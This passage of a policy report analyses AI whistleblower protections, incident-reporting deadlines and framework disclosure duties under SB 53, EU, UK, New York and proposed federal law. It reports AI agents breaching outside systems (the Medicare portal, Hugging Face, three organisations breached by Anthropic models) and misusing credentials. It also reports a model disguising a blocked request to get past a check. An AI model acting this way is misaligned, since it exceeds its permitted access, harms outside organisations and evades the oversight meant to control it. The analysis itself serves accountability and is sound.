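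### The anonymous internal process

Large developers must also give covered employees a reasonable way to report these matters to the company anonymously. They must send the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the report.

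These duties go beyond some of the promises in OpenAI's policy. SB 53 would entitle the evaluator to monthly updates on her concern about a catastrophic danger, while OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns has no deadline. The rule about accused directors also removes them from the review, whereas Anthropic's guarantee for complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer only adds a board member to the recipients.

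The law leaves the company to decide what a "reasonable" process is. LawAI observes that an in-house legal team could run the channel, and that SB 53 does not explicitly prohibit a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. It also finds that an employee can use the channel if she believes something in good faith, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause to believe it. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel correctly and still lose a retaliation claim.

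Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through a notice in the workplace or in writing each year. That should help staff who don't know a channel exists. It would help more if developers told each employee whether they consider her covered.

### Who falls outside SB 53

An engineer who works on a chatbot's billing system might notice that an internal agent has been using credentials it should not have. He is probably not a covered employee, because he has no responsibility for safety incidents. If he believes the company is breaking its published framework, California's general whistleblower law still protects a report to his manager, to someone with authority to investigate or to a government agency. If the agent's behaviour is dangerous but breaks no law, neither statute clearly protects him.

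A court might interpret "covered employee" more broadly. LawAI suggests the term could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, which might be a large share of the staff at an AI developer. Until a court decides, the engineer cannot rely on that reading. He could tell a colleague on the safety team, who would be covered, though she would need enough evidence of her own to have reasonable cause.

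Contractors are in a weaker position because both SB 53 and California's general law protect only employees. A freelance tester hired to make a model misbehave has no protection under either, even if her whole job is to find dangers. LawAI thinks that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is an employee. People who rate answers through data-work platforms would seldom meet that description. If one of them worked for a vendor, the general law might protect her from the vendor, but the developer could still ask the vendor to take her off the project. SB 53 also doesn't protect outside organisations that evaluate models.

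Early drafts of the bill covered contractors, directors and corporate officers, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final amendment limited the protection to employees with risk roles. One argument for the limit is that these employees are best placed to judge the danger, so their reports are better informed. But an outside tip alerted Anthropic to the contractors who used a stolen key, and several of the failures at AI developers in 2026 involved systems that people without risk roles used every day. The narrower definition may improve the average report but exclude some of the most useful ones.

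### Remedies in California

If a developer retaliates, a covered employee can sue. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even if she had not reported.

This rule suits disputes like Aschenbrenner's. If it had applied, and he had shown that the memo contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have needed strong evidence that it would have dismissed him only for sharing the document. Records of how it treated others who shared similar documents would have been particularly useful. The rule would help the executive dismissed in January 2026 only if the law protected her reports. Concerns about child safety in a consumer product would probably not count as a catastrophic risk, so she would need to show that she had reported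 a violation of some law.

A court can also order temporary relief before the case ends, such as stopping a dismissal. In deciding, it must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. Speed matters because an employee who loses access to the company's systems also loses access to most of the evidence.

Commentators disagree about what damages a whistleblower could win. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises SB 53 for lacking compensatory and punitive damages, and predicts lawsuits over what relief is available. LawAI expects whistleblowers who win their cases to receive damages through California's wider labour law. SB 53 authorises attorney's fees and preserves remedies under other state laws, which supports LawAI's reading. The drafters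 could still have avoided the dispute by listing damages in the law.

The public penalties for retaliation are small. LawAI puts the maximum fine at $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. The larger fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply when a developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, but not when it retaliates. A company would therefore worry more about a lawsuit and the publicity than about the fine.

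SB 53 also only partly covers agreements like the one Kokotajlo refused to sign. It bars a developer from using a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting protected matters to the Attorney General or the other permitted recipients. But it does not prevent a company from paying a departing employee never to criticise it in public.

From 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the reports received from covered employees. This may be the first independent evidence of how many people use this route. A low number would be hard to interpret, because staff may be resolving problems internally or may not know that they are covered.

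### The European Union

The EU Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law that member states have adopted into national law, has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. OpenAI's policy lists the people the directive protects, including former employees, job applicants, contractors, subcontractors, suppliers, shareholders and board members. A freelance tester in Berlin could therefore receive protection that one in San Francisco would lack. The Berlin tester may report internally or go straight to an authority, and needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true.

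The Directive covers a wide range of people but protects only reports about breaches of EU law, and a model can be dangerous without any breach. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a skipped test might count as a breach. This is less certain for a model that the company uses only internally, because people dispute how far the Act applies before a model reaches the market. National laws can go further. According to OpenAI's policy, staff in Ireland can also report actions that endanger health, safety or the environment.

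The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, opened an online tool for whistleblowers in November 2025. People who work with a model developer can use it to report suspected breaches anonymously, and the Office can reply through the same system. For the tool's first eight months, the Directive did not yet protect people for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

An employee in California can probably use the tool too, but her legal protection would be doubtful. SB 53 does not list the AI Office as a recipient, and an EU rule is not a Californian or federal law. OpenAI's promise seems broader here, since it covers reports to any national agency authorised to receive them. OpenAI explicitly counts an EU body as such an agency in its EU appendix, but it is unclear whether it would do so outside that appendix.

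Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models commit to a healthy risk culture. The signs of such a culture listed in the Code include telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against people who give authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. The non-retaliation example covers reports of dangers as well as legal breaches, whereas the Directive generally covers only breaches. But an employee could hardly sue on it, because the Code presents it as an example of good culture.

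British staff, including many at Google DeepMind, depend on the UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998. Britain left the EU before it had to implement the Directive and never did so, despite Transformer's suggestion that many of the Directive's protections still apply in the UK. The 1998 Act covers workers, including many agency staff, and protects reports that someone's health or safety is in danger. In this respect, a British evaluator may have better protection than a Californian one whose concern falls below the catastrophic threshold.

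### New York and the federal bill

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes safety duties on frontier developers but contains no whistleblower protection. Staff have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which, according to LawAI, covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if only one person is at risk. The omission therefore matters less than it would elsewhere. But New York's law does not require an AI developer to run an anonymous channel or give its board quarterly updates.

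The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would create national protection for current and former employees and independent contractors. It would cover reports of a breach of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. The people they could report to include regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, and people inside the company with authority to act.

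Sayidali and colleagues use OpenAI's Hugging Face incident to explain the difference. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body would have had no clear federal protection. SB 53 would have protected her only if she had a risk-related role and reasonable cause to fear harm on a catastrophic scale, while the bill would require only a substantial and specific danger that the company was failing to address.

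Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not made a final decision after 180 days, the employee could take the case to federal court and request a jury trial. Remedies would include reinstatement, twice the lost pay, and compensation that covers legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or require private arbitration first. The bill would not pay awards to whistleblowers. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes that AI staff can sometimes already use the Dodd-Frank Act, the law behind the SEC's programme, if a company violates securities law when marketing its technology or seeking investors.

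AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) supports the bill and says it already performs well against best practice, but calls for it to be strengthened. One weakness of the bill is its treatment of vendors' workers. It defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work, and protects internal reports made to people who work for that employer. Read literally, the bill would protect a vendor's worker who told the vendor about a stolen key, but perhaps not one who told the AI developer's security team, which could cancel the key. Congress could fix this by also covering reports to the company whose systems the person uses.

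The bill has not become law. Twenty-two groups have urged the Senate committee handling it to act, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending afterwards, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

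Congress could also weaken the existing protections. A separate House package would replace state safety laws for frontier models with federal rules, according to the office of one of its authors, quoted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If the package replaced all of SB 53 before Congress passed Grassley's protections or something similar, staff in California could lose their right to report catastrophic dangers that don't involve breaking the law.

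| Law | Who it protects | Does it cover dangers that break no law? | Recipients outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees with a role in managing serious safety incidents | Yes, above the catastrophic threshold | Attorney General and federal authorities |
| California, general law | All employees | No | Government and law enforcement agencies |
| New York, general law | Employees and contractors | Yes, for public health or safety | Public bodies |
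| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers, applicants and others | Generally no | Designated authorities, and the public in limited cases |
| Federal bill, not yet law | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Yes, if the company fails to respond appropriately | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress |

### Authorities, the press and the public

An employee who takes the same information to a journalist instead of an authority usually loses most of this protection. OpenAI lists media leaks as an example of misconduct. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent, and the federal bill does not include the press among the recipients of protected reports.

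The EU is the main exception. OpenAI's European appendix says the law may protect someone who goes public in any of three situations: she has already reported the matter and seen no appropriate action within the legal time limit; she reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest; or she reasonably believes that an authority would expose her to retaliation, or that someone would conceal or destroy the evidence. These protections apply only to breaches of EU law, unless a national law is broader.

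Security is a strong reason to limit reporting outside the company. An employee at an AI developer may know how to disable a monitor, where the company stores model weights, or what a helpful-only model said about a pathogen. If she gives this information to a newspaper and has misjudged the risk, nobody can take it back, and competitors and foreign governments can read whatever the newspaper publishes. Transformer acknowledges that executives reasonably fear staff releasing trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing, and OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that lawmakers have to weigh employers' legitimate interest in secrecy against the value of disclosure.

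An authority can receive such details more safely. California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law, so a journalist or a rival cannot obtain them through a public records request. State officials may still share a report with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but they must first strongly consider trade secrets, security and public safety. LawAI adds that the state does not require the Attorney General's channel to keep the employee's identity confidential.

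Advocates of wider protection reply that an authority may be unable to act on a report. LawAI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the danger breaks no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A Californian employee whose concern involves lawful conduct and falls below SB 53's threshold may have no one outside the company to whom they can report with legal protection. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst quoted by Transformer, thinks that even public health standards might not clearly cover harms such as AI persuasion. In these cases, a journalist may be the only person outside the company an employee can turn to.

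A Transformer writer who has worked with many whistleblowers in other fields says almost all of them had tried an official channel before approaching the media or legislators. His sources are a biased sample, because people whose companies solved the problem had no reason to contact him. But their experience suggests that better official channels would prevent some leaks.

Contracts can also silence people after they leave. Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, from promoting her critical book about the company. The federal bill would prevent employers from using arbitration to block retaliation claims brought under it, but it would not create a right to publish a book.

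A reasonable compromise would extend the EU's conditions for going public to serious dangers that break no law. It could protect disclosing a safety failure more strongly than disclosing the technical details. An evaluator could then reveal that a company had launched a model internally without a promised test, provided that she had already told an authority and it had not acted. She would not be protected if she published the test questions or a way around the model's safeguards. This would give authorities and companies a reason to respond before the deadline, though some risk would remain, since even a general warning can help a competitor or point an attacker to a weakness.

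Until something like this exists, an evaluator in California is safest if she can describe the problem as a breach of the company's published framework. She can report it to the Attorney General without telling the company. If she speaks to a reporter instead, she cannot count on protection from either SB 53 or OpenAI's policy, even if everything she says is true.

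## How incidents are reported, from first notice to the authorities

An employee with a concern can usually take a few days to decide whom to tell, but an incident leaves less time because an agent may still be running, or an outside organisation may not know that someone has been in its systems. The company also has to tell the people affected and sometimes a government. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had a record of this by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. The government now plans a law on reporting such incidents.

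### From notice to review

Suppose an engineer leaves an internal agent gathering public statistics overnight and later finds that it has opened private files on another organisation's server. A complete process for handling this would have eight steps: notice to the company's responders, containment, preservation of logs, a severity rating, a decision by a named person, notice to those affected, notice to authorities, and a review. Developers have published little about their procedures for these steps, and most of what outsiders know comes from accounts of particular incidents.

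The engineer first needs a contact who answers at any hour. It is unclear whether Anthropic's emergency system for harmful use of its services covers an accident with an employee's own agent. An OpenAI employee could go to the security investigators, but waiting up to two business days for an acknowledgement would be too slow while the agent is still running. OpenAI presumably has a faster, unpublished route for emergencies.

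Containment means stopping the agent and cancelling its credentials, even before anyone knows what it was trying to do. The stolen key at Anthropic and the model OpenAI withdrew from its staff show that both companies can cut off access. But these cases don't establish whether an engineer may shut down a colleague's agent herself, and a written procedure should settle that in advance.

She also must not wipe the machine, because the logs may be the only way to find out what the agent touched. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said the search covered 50 petabytes, with AI flagging material for people to examine, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. If OpenAI had deleted those records after 30 days, the evidence would have been gone before the search began.

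The severity rating determines how many people drop their other work and whether a legal deadline applies, but it can be hard to get right from inside the company. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), drawing on the company's statement, lists four Australian organisations affected by activity that OpenAI found in its search. At Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, a model gained non-public access and retrieved internal files. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency, OpenAI's agents appear to have downloaded only public material. OpenAI could not tell how much of what its agents retrieved from a Victorian health agency should have been open to them, because that depended on the agency's own policies. A developer may therefore be unable to finish rating an incident until it has spoken to the affected organisation,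 which is a good reason to make contact early.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a severity scale for internal incidents or said who decides whether to notify outsiders. Developers could start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for a hypothetical company. It sets reporting deadlines according to severity and clearly assigns responsibility for risks, though METR does not claim that it represents best practice. In the engineer's case, the person who decides should not run the team whose agent caused the problem. That person should also have a deputy, since agents work through nights and weekends.

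In October 2026, Lehane described how OpenAI notifies affected organisations. The company contacts an organisation as soon as it is "confident" that it has identified an incident, but it doesn't commit to a deadline. For incidents found in its continuing search, it lets the organisation decide whether to be named, and publishes only a general account if the organisation declines. This is considerate towards an organisation that may still have a weakness to fix, but outsiders can't check OpenAI's account with an organisation that isn't named.

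### Near misses and the fear of punishment

The engineer may be tempted not to report the incident if she gave the agent permissions it should not have had, because her report would also reveal her own breach. She could delete the session, correct the settings and hope that nobody at the other organisation notices. A promise not to retaliate protects her from punishment for reporting, but not for the breach itself. At OpenAI, a security team could treat even an honest mistake as misconduct.

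Companies probably lose the most information about *near misses*, incidents that almost caused harm. Nobody outside the company has a reason to complain about them, so the employee involved may be the only one who knows. Near misses can also be the best warning. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that just before the breach, OpenAI's agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. If an alert about the failed attempt had stopped the agent, the breach would not have happened.

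US aviation has dealt with the same problem for half a century. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA confidential reports of mistakes and hazards, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except those about accidents or crimes, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached.

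The FAA may still learn of a violation in some other way. It can then record a finding against the person, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if they meet four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person lacked the qualifications or competence for the job.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
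- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned of it or should have.

These conditions give people a reason to report quickly even if they expect someone else to notice. It also matters that NASA has no power over anyone's licence. The system receives tens of thousands of reports a year, which is good evidence that people trust it enough to use it. That total doesn't show what share of mistakes people report, since nobody knows how many they keep to themselves.

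No AI developer appears to have published a comparable rule. One reason may be that aviation's immunity limits what a regulator can do, while an AI engineer mostly fears her employer. Many US airlines also have an Aviation Safety Action Program, which fits her case better. The airline, the FAA and usually a union review employees' reports together, and the airline generally agrees not to discipline people whose reports the group accepts. A developer could set up a similar group and include someone outside the reporter's management chain.

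A developer would need to change the conditions. Ten days is too long when an agent may still be running, so the developer might require a report within a few hours of noticing. It would be sensible to exclude deliberate breaches, theft of weights and tampering with logs, but excluding accidents would be a mistake. In aviation, investigators learn about a crash whether or not the pilot reports it. A breach of someone else's server can remain unknown for months, so the company most needs to hear from engineers whose agents have done damage.

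Managers may object that forgiveness encourages carelessness. Limiting how often one person can claim immunity would help, as the FAA's five-year condition does. The company could still narrow the engineer's permissions or require more training. But if she loses access to the models for months, she and her colleagues will see that as punishment, whatever the company calls it, and the next person may not report an incident.

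### Legal deadlines and what triggers them

The legal deadlines apply to the company. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

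Members of the public can use the same reporting system, so an employee could too. She would be safer reporting to the Attorney General, because SB 53 does not list the Office of Emergency Services among the recipients of protected whistleblower reports.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is loss of control of a model, resulting in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, with the same high threshold that limits whistleblower protection. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

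Kwon and Casper note that New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours once it takes effect. Delaney and colleagues describe the act's text as substantially identical to SB 53's, so it probably excludes most of the events that SB 53 excludes.

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice have two days to make a first report to the AI Office about a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Further reports are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. According to Kwon and Casper, the reporting duty applies throughout a model's lifecycle, which should include internal use.

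Most of the internal incidents disclosed in 2026 would probably fall below these thresholds, as a comparison with the definitions suggests.

| Internal event | SB 53, and probably RAISE | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors use a stolen key to reach an unreleased model | No, if nobody is hurt | Only if the breach counts as serious |
| Someone copies model weights, but nobody is hurt | No | Yes, within five days |
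| Biology classifiers are off for eleven months, with no known harm | No | Probably not |
| An agent deletes colleagues' computing jobs | No | Probably not |
| A model disguises a request after a check has blocked it | Only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not, without serious harm |
| An agent opens private files at an outside organisation | Probably not | Possibly, within five days |

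The second row is the most surprising, because if a thief copied the weights of a frontier model, SB 53 would not require a report until someone had died or been injured. The event in the fifth row, which happened with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, is difficult because the developer has to judge whether the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and has an interest in deciding that the behaviour does not.

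These laws also count the deadline from when the developer learns of the incident, not from when it happens. This is fair, since nobody can report an incident they don't know about. But a company that rarely examines its logs will find fewer incidents to report, so a short deadline may do little unless someone also checks whether the company is looking for them.

### The Medicare breach

The documents tabled in parliament show how long each stage took in the best-recorded case so far. Information Age gives the times up to 15 September. Most of the later dates come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that relays *Guardian* reporting.

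| Australian date, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | An internal OpenAI agent gets into the Medicare statistics portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency |
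| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | The government makes the breach public |

The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and it ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI had asked it to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. It retrieved both public and non-public data, but OpenAI says it has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

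Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find it. The date of discovery is not public. The documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, and the company says mid-August. At least another 29 days passed before OpenAI sent the email. The interval from breach to notice was 83 days in both American and Australian time. Bot Mutiny counts 84, but this mixes an American date with an Australian one.

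Those 29 days are nearly twice California's 15-day limit, almost six times the EU Code's limit for a serious cybersecurity breach, and almost ten times New York's 72 hours. But OpenAI probably did not break any of these rules. The breach injured nobody, New York's law was not yet in force, and the EU Code probably does not cover an attack on an Australian agency by a model that was never on the European market. The deadlines are still a useful guide to what legislators consider a reasonable time. Even if they had applied, they would have done little for Services Australia, because they require a developer to tell the authorities in California, New York or Brussels, not the organisation its model broke into.

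OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waiting can prevent false alarms, which waste the time of people who have real attacks to deal with, but the extra weeks did not make this notice accurate. On 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. In a statement reproduced by IT-Online later that month, it listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the first message might have left compromised credentials in use. An earlier notice, marked as preliminary and followed by corrections, would have served Services Australia better.

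The way OpenAI sent the notice also caused delay. The inbox was meant for tips from the public about security weaknesses, and Services Australia checked it once a day, so the email went unread for about 35 hours. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff began by testing whether the weakness was real. They might have moved faster if the email had begun by saying that an OpenAI model had already broken in. A phone call to the Australian Signals Directorate could have saved five days. OpenAI's leaders also had a chance to raise the matter in person when Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Sam Altman earlier in September. The government formally heard of the breach about a week later.

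The government was also slow to respond. OpenAI had offered in its email to brief the agency's security teams and provide evidence, but Services Australia did not contact the company for 12 days. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, when criticising OpenAI's delay, also said investigators would look at why government systems had not detected the breach.

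OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company admitted its initial responses "fell short". Kwon said OpenAI had introduced measures to prevent a repeat, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

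The government also ordered a rapid review by its own agencies and published 18 recommendations in November. It did not release the findings or the report itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Services Australia took part in the review, although its own portal and inbox were part of the problem. Marles said the review found the country's cyber defences strong, but without the report, outsiders can't tell how closely the review examined the agency's part in the delay.

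### Hugging Face and Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI found the Medicare breach because a larger incident had prompted it to search its records. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

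In this case, the victim noticed the attack first and disclosed it publicly four days before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. A legal deadline would not have helped, because it would not have begun until OpenAI knew of the incident. The attack was also conspicuous. METR, in a brief independent investigation published on 26 August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI still needed a week after the attack ended to trace it to them. This makes it less surprising that a single agent's visit to a statistics portal went unnoticed for weeks.

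Hugging Face's disclosure of the attack may have led to the discovery of the Medicare breach in Australia. Without it, OpenAI might have taken longer to recognise its agents' part in the attack and to begin the search that found the breach. Organisations that suffer such attacks can therefore help other victims by going public, even before they know who was responsible.

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported the next day that three of Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, with the earliest breach in April. The public learned of that breach three to four months after it happened. It is unclear who noticed it first, when Anthropic found out, and how soon it told the three organisations. Without those dates, Anthropic's response can't be fairly compared with the 29 days OpenAI took in Australia. The disclosure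 came ten days after OpenAI identified its agents in the Hugging Face attack, so Anthropic may have searched its own records for the same reason, though this is speculation.

The companies could make such comparisons easy by publishing four dates for each incident: when it happened, when they discovered it, when they told those affected and when they told an authority. Publishing these dates would not help an attacker. The Hugging Face case has one advantage over the other two, because METR examined it independently and published its findings within about five weeks of OpenAI's discovery.

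### Australia's planned reporting duty

Australia had no rule requiring a developer to disclose such a breach, so the companies decided whether and when to disclose it. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to do so. In October, Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately.

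Lehane replied that some governments expect a deep analysis, while others want to know as soon as the company does. He suggested common standards like those for reporting software vulnerabilities, with each government setting its own deadline. The comparison is imperfect because a researcher who reports a vulnerability has usually found a weakness that others might exploit, whereas OpenAI's model had already exploited one. Governments that want different amounts of detail could still all receive a short first notice, like the one the EU Code provides for.

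On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reports that a new regulator will be able to impose large fines and that developers will have to alert the government quickly when something goes wrong. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* describes immediate reporting as mandatory. The recommendation, however, is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government most likely intends to go further than the recommendation in the AI legislation it plans for 2027. Disclosure remains voluntary until parliament passes that law.

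The proposed trigger is much broader than California's. It would include "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", with no mention of deaths or injuries, so it should cover another breach like the one at Medicare. Read literally, it might also cover every time an internal agent ignores an instruction. Nearly all the flags from Anthropic's monitoring concern nothing serious, and a regulator that received even a small fraction of them would struggle to find the important ones. A workable law could require immediate notice when a model enters someone else's systems without permission, and let companies report internal near misses in a periodic summary.

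The government is also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent their models from breaking the law. The police did not investigate the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The threat of prosecution would give developers a stronger reason to prevent breaches, but also a stronger reason not to report them. The government seems to have anticipated this, since companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, according to the same article.

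That would give developers something like the bargain that US aviation offers pilots, but the protection would go to the company. If an engineer reported her own mistake within the hour, her employer could meet the deadline, escape a fine and still dismiss her. Australia could prevent this by protecting only companies that don't punish staff who promptly report inadvertent mistakes.

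## What the law requires developers to disclose about internal use

Incident laws apply after something has gone wrong, but California also requires large developers to explain in advance how they manage severe risks, including risks from models that only their staff use, and to do what they said they would. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the EU's AI Act may impose some of the same requirements.

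### How a voluntary promise becomes binding

A developer can usually abandon a voluntary safety framework without breaking any law. SB 53 makes this illegal for large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue and more than 10^26 computing operations used in training. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

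The bill that the California Legislature passed requires each of these companies to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally" and how it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. It must also address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If a company breaks its own framework, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

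For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million, according to a list of amendments from the California State Assembly.

Delaney and colleagues point out that SB 53 also sets no minimum standard for the framework, so each company decides what to promise. A company that names the approver and sets an end date for each permission has more to comply with, and so takes on more legal risk, than a less careful one that promises only to "limit access to staff who need it". A company can also rewrite its framework without anyone's consent. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so staff could apparently work under weaker rules for a month before outsiders find out.

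### Whether the law reaches unpublished staff rules

SB 53 can apply to a staff rule if a developer's framework contains it, even though the law doesn't mention acceptable use policies or employee handbooks. Suppose a framework says that only people with individual approval may use a helpful-only model, and a manager lets his whole team share one account for a month. The Attorney General could argue that the company failed to follow its framework. The company might reply that it had promised to run an approval system, not that nobody would evade it.

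If the same rule appeared only in the handbook, the shared account would be just as dangerous but would not by itself violate SB 53. The answer is less clear if the framework requires staff to follow the handbook, because a court would have to decide whether the handbook had become part of the framework. Developers therefore have a legal reason to keep detailed rules in internal documents, which outsiders can't read and the Attorney General may be unable to enforce.

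The law also bans a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. The ban covers statements made outside the framework, so it could apply to a claim about staff access in a blog post. It exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which did not account for the missing biology classifiers on the company's feedback platforms, shows how the exemption might work. If the people responsible for the report did not know about the gap, they acted in good faith, but the company might still have to explain why it was reasonable not to have tested those platforms.

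Anthropic also has two documents: the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53, and the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its promises about anonymous reports and who may read its risk reports. Unless the compliance framework repeats those promises, to penalize Anthropic for breaking them the Attorney General would have to show that the scaling policy is legally part of the framework or that Anthropic made a false statement. A false statement would be difficult to show if Anthropic intended to keep a promise when it published it and broke it later.

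### What California receives

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months, but a developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule by telling the Office in writing, and does not need the Office's agreement.

SB 53 does not list what a summary must contain. Kwon and Casper note that the state receives no underlying test data, methods or raw incident logs, and has no independent way to verify what the company writes. A one-page statement that the company had assessed its strongest internal model and found the risk low might meet the requirement. The high threshold for catastrophic risk keeps most internal incidents out of the reports due within 15 days, and would probably keep them out of the summaries too.

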